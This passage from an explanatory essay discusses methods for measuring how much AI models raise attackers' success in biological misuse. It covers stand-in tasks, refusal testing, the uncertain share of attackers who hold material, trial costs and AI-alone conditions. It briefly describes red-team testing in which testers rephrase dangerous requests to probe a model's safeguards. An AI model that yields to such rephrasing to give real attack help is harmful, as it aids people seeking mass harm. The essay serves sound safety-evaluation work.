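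Using harmless stand-ins removes most of the danger, as in the Active Site trial, where the virus doesn't cause disease. But success on a harmless task may not predict success on a dangerous one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes checking stand-ins by how well they predict results on other, similar tasks, and suggests requiring an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. That threshold is low, since a stand-in could pass while leaving almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

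Safeguards may also make a model refuse to correct a dangerous protocol when it would correct a harmless one, so a test with harmless stand-ins measures the model's ability rather than the help an attacker would get. Researchers can measure refusals separately using dangerous requests, stopping once the model has agreed or refused to help so that no one completes the material. They should let testers rephrase their requests, because attackers will.

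### Nobody knows how many attackers hold what

The uplift for each group doesn't depend on how many attackers belong to it, so researchers can measure Ana's 2 points and Ben's 25 without knowing how common attackers like Ben are. They need to know that only to estimate total harm. The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining uplift with the number of potential attackers, how likely they are to pursue harmful goals and how likely they are to succeed in real conditions.

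When the share of attackers who hold the material is unknown, a range reflects that uncertainty better than a single average. In the invented example, the average uplift is 2.02 points if one attacker in 1,000 holds the material, 2.23 if one in 100 does, and 4.3 if one in ten does. Holders account for most of the extra successes once they make up more than about 7.4% of attackers. An analyst may be able to judge whether the share is more likely above or below 7.4% without knowing it exactly.

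The model can also raise the share. In the example, the material adds 15 points without a model and 38 with one, so attackers have more reason to steal or buy it once they have a good model. If more of them do, an estimate of the share from past cases would be too low.

### Too many combinations

A trial that tested every combination of four levels of completeness, three of correctness and three of skill, with and without a model, would need 72 groups. With 54 people in each group, it would need 3,888 participants for a single kind of material. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* calls this kind of research expensive and slow, and concludes that cost strictly limits its role in the ongoing assessment of AI risk.

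Researchers can't test each factor separately and add up the results, because they would miss any interaction between the factors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) similarly says that combining AI agents with specialised biological tools may create capabilities that aren't apparent when evaluators test either one alone.

Researchers could narrow the choice more cheaply by first testing models without people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends including an AI-alone condition in every uplift study. Researchers could run this condition with dozens of versions of the material, find where completeness or correctness changes the result most, and recruit people only for those versions. This would work well for software and documents, but less well for laboratory protocols, where a correct answer is only part of the task.

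Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a small uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks. This saves money but can miss uplift elsewhere. One of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests running large human studies periodically, since they may not be feasible for every model. Developers could run the AI-alone tests with and without the material on each new release, and repeat the four-arm trial when the gap between the two results changes substantially.
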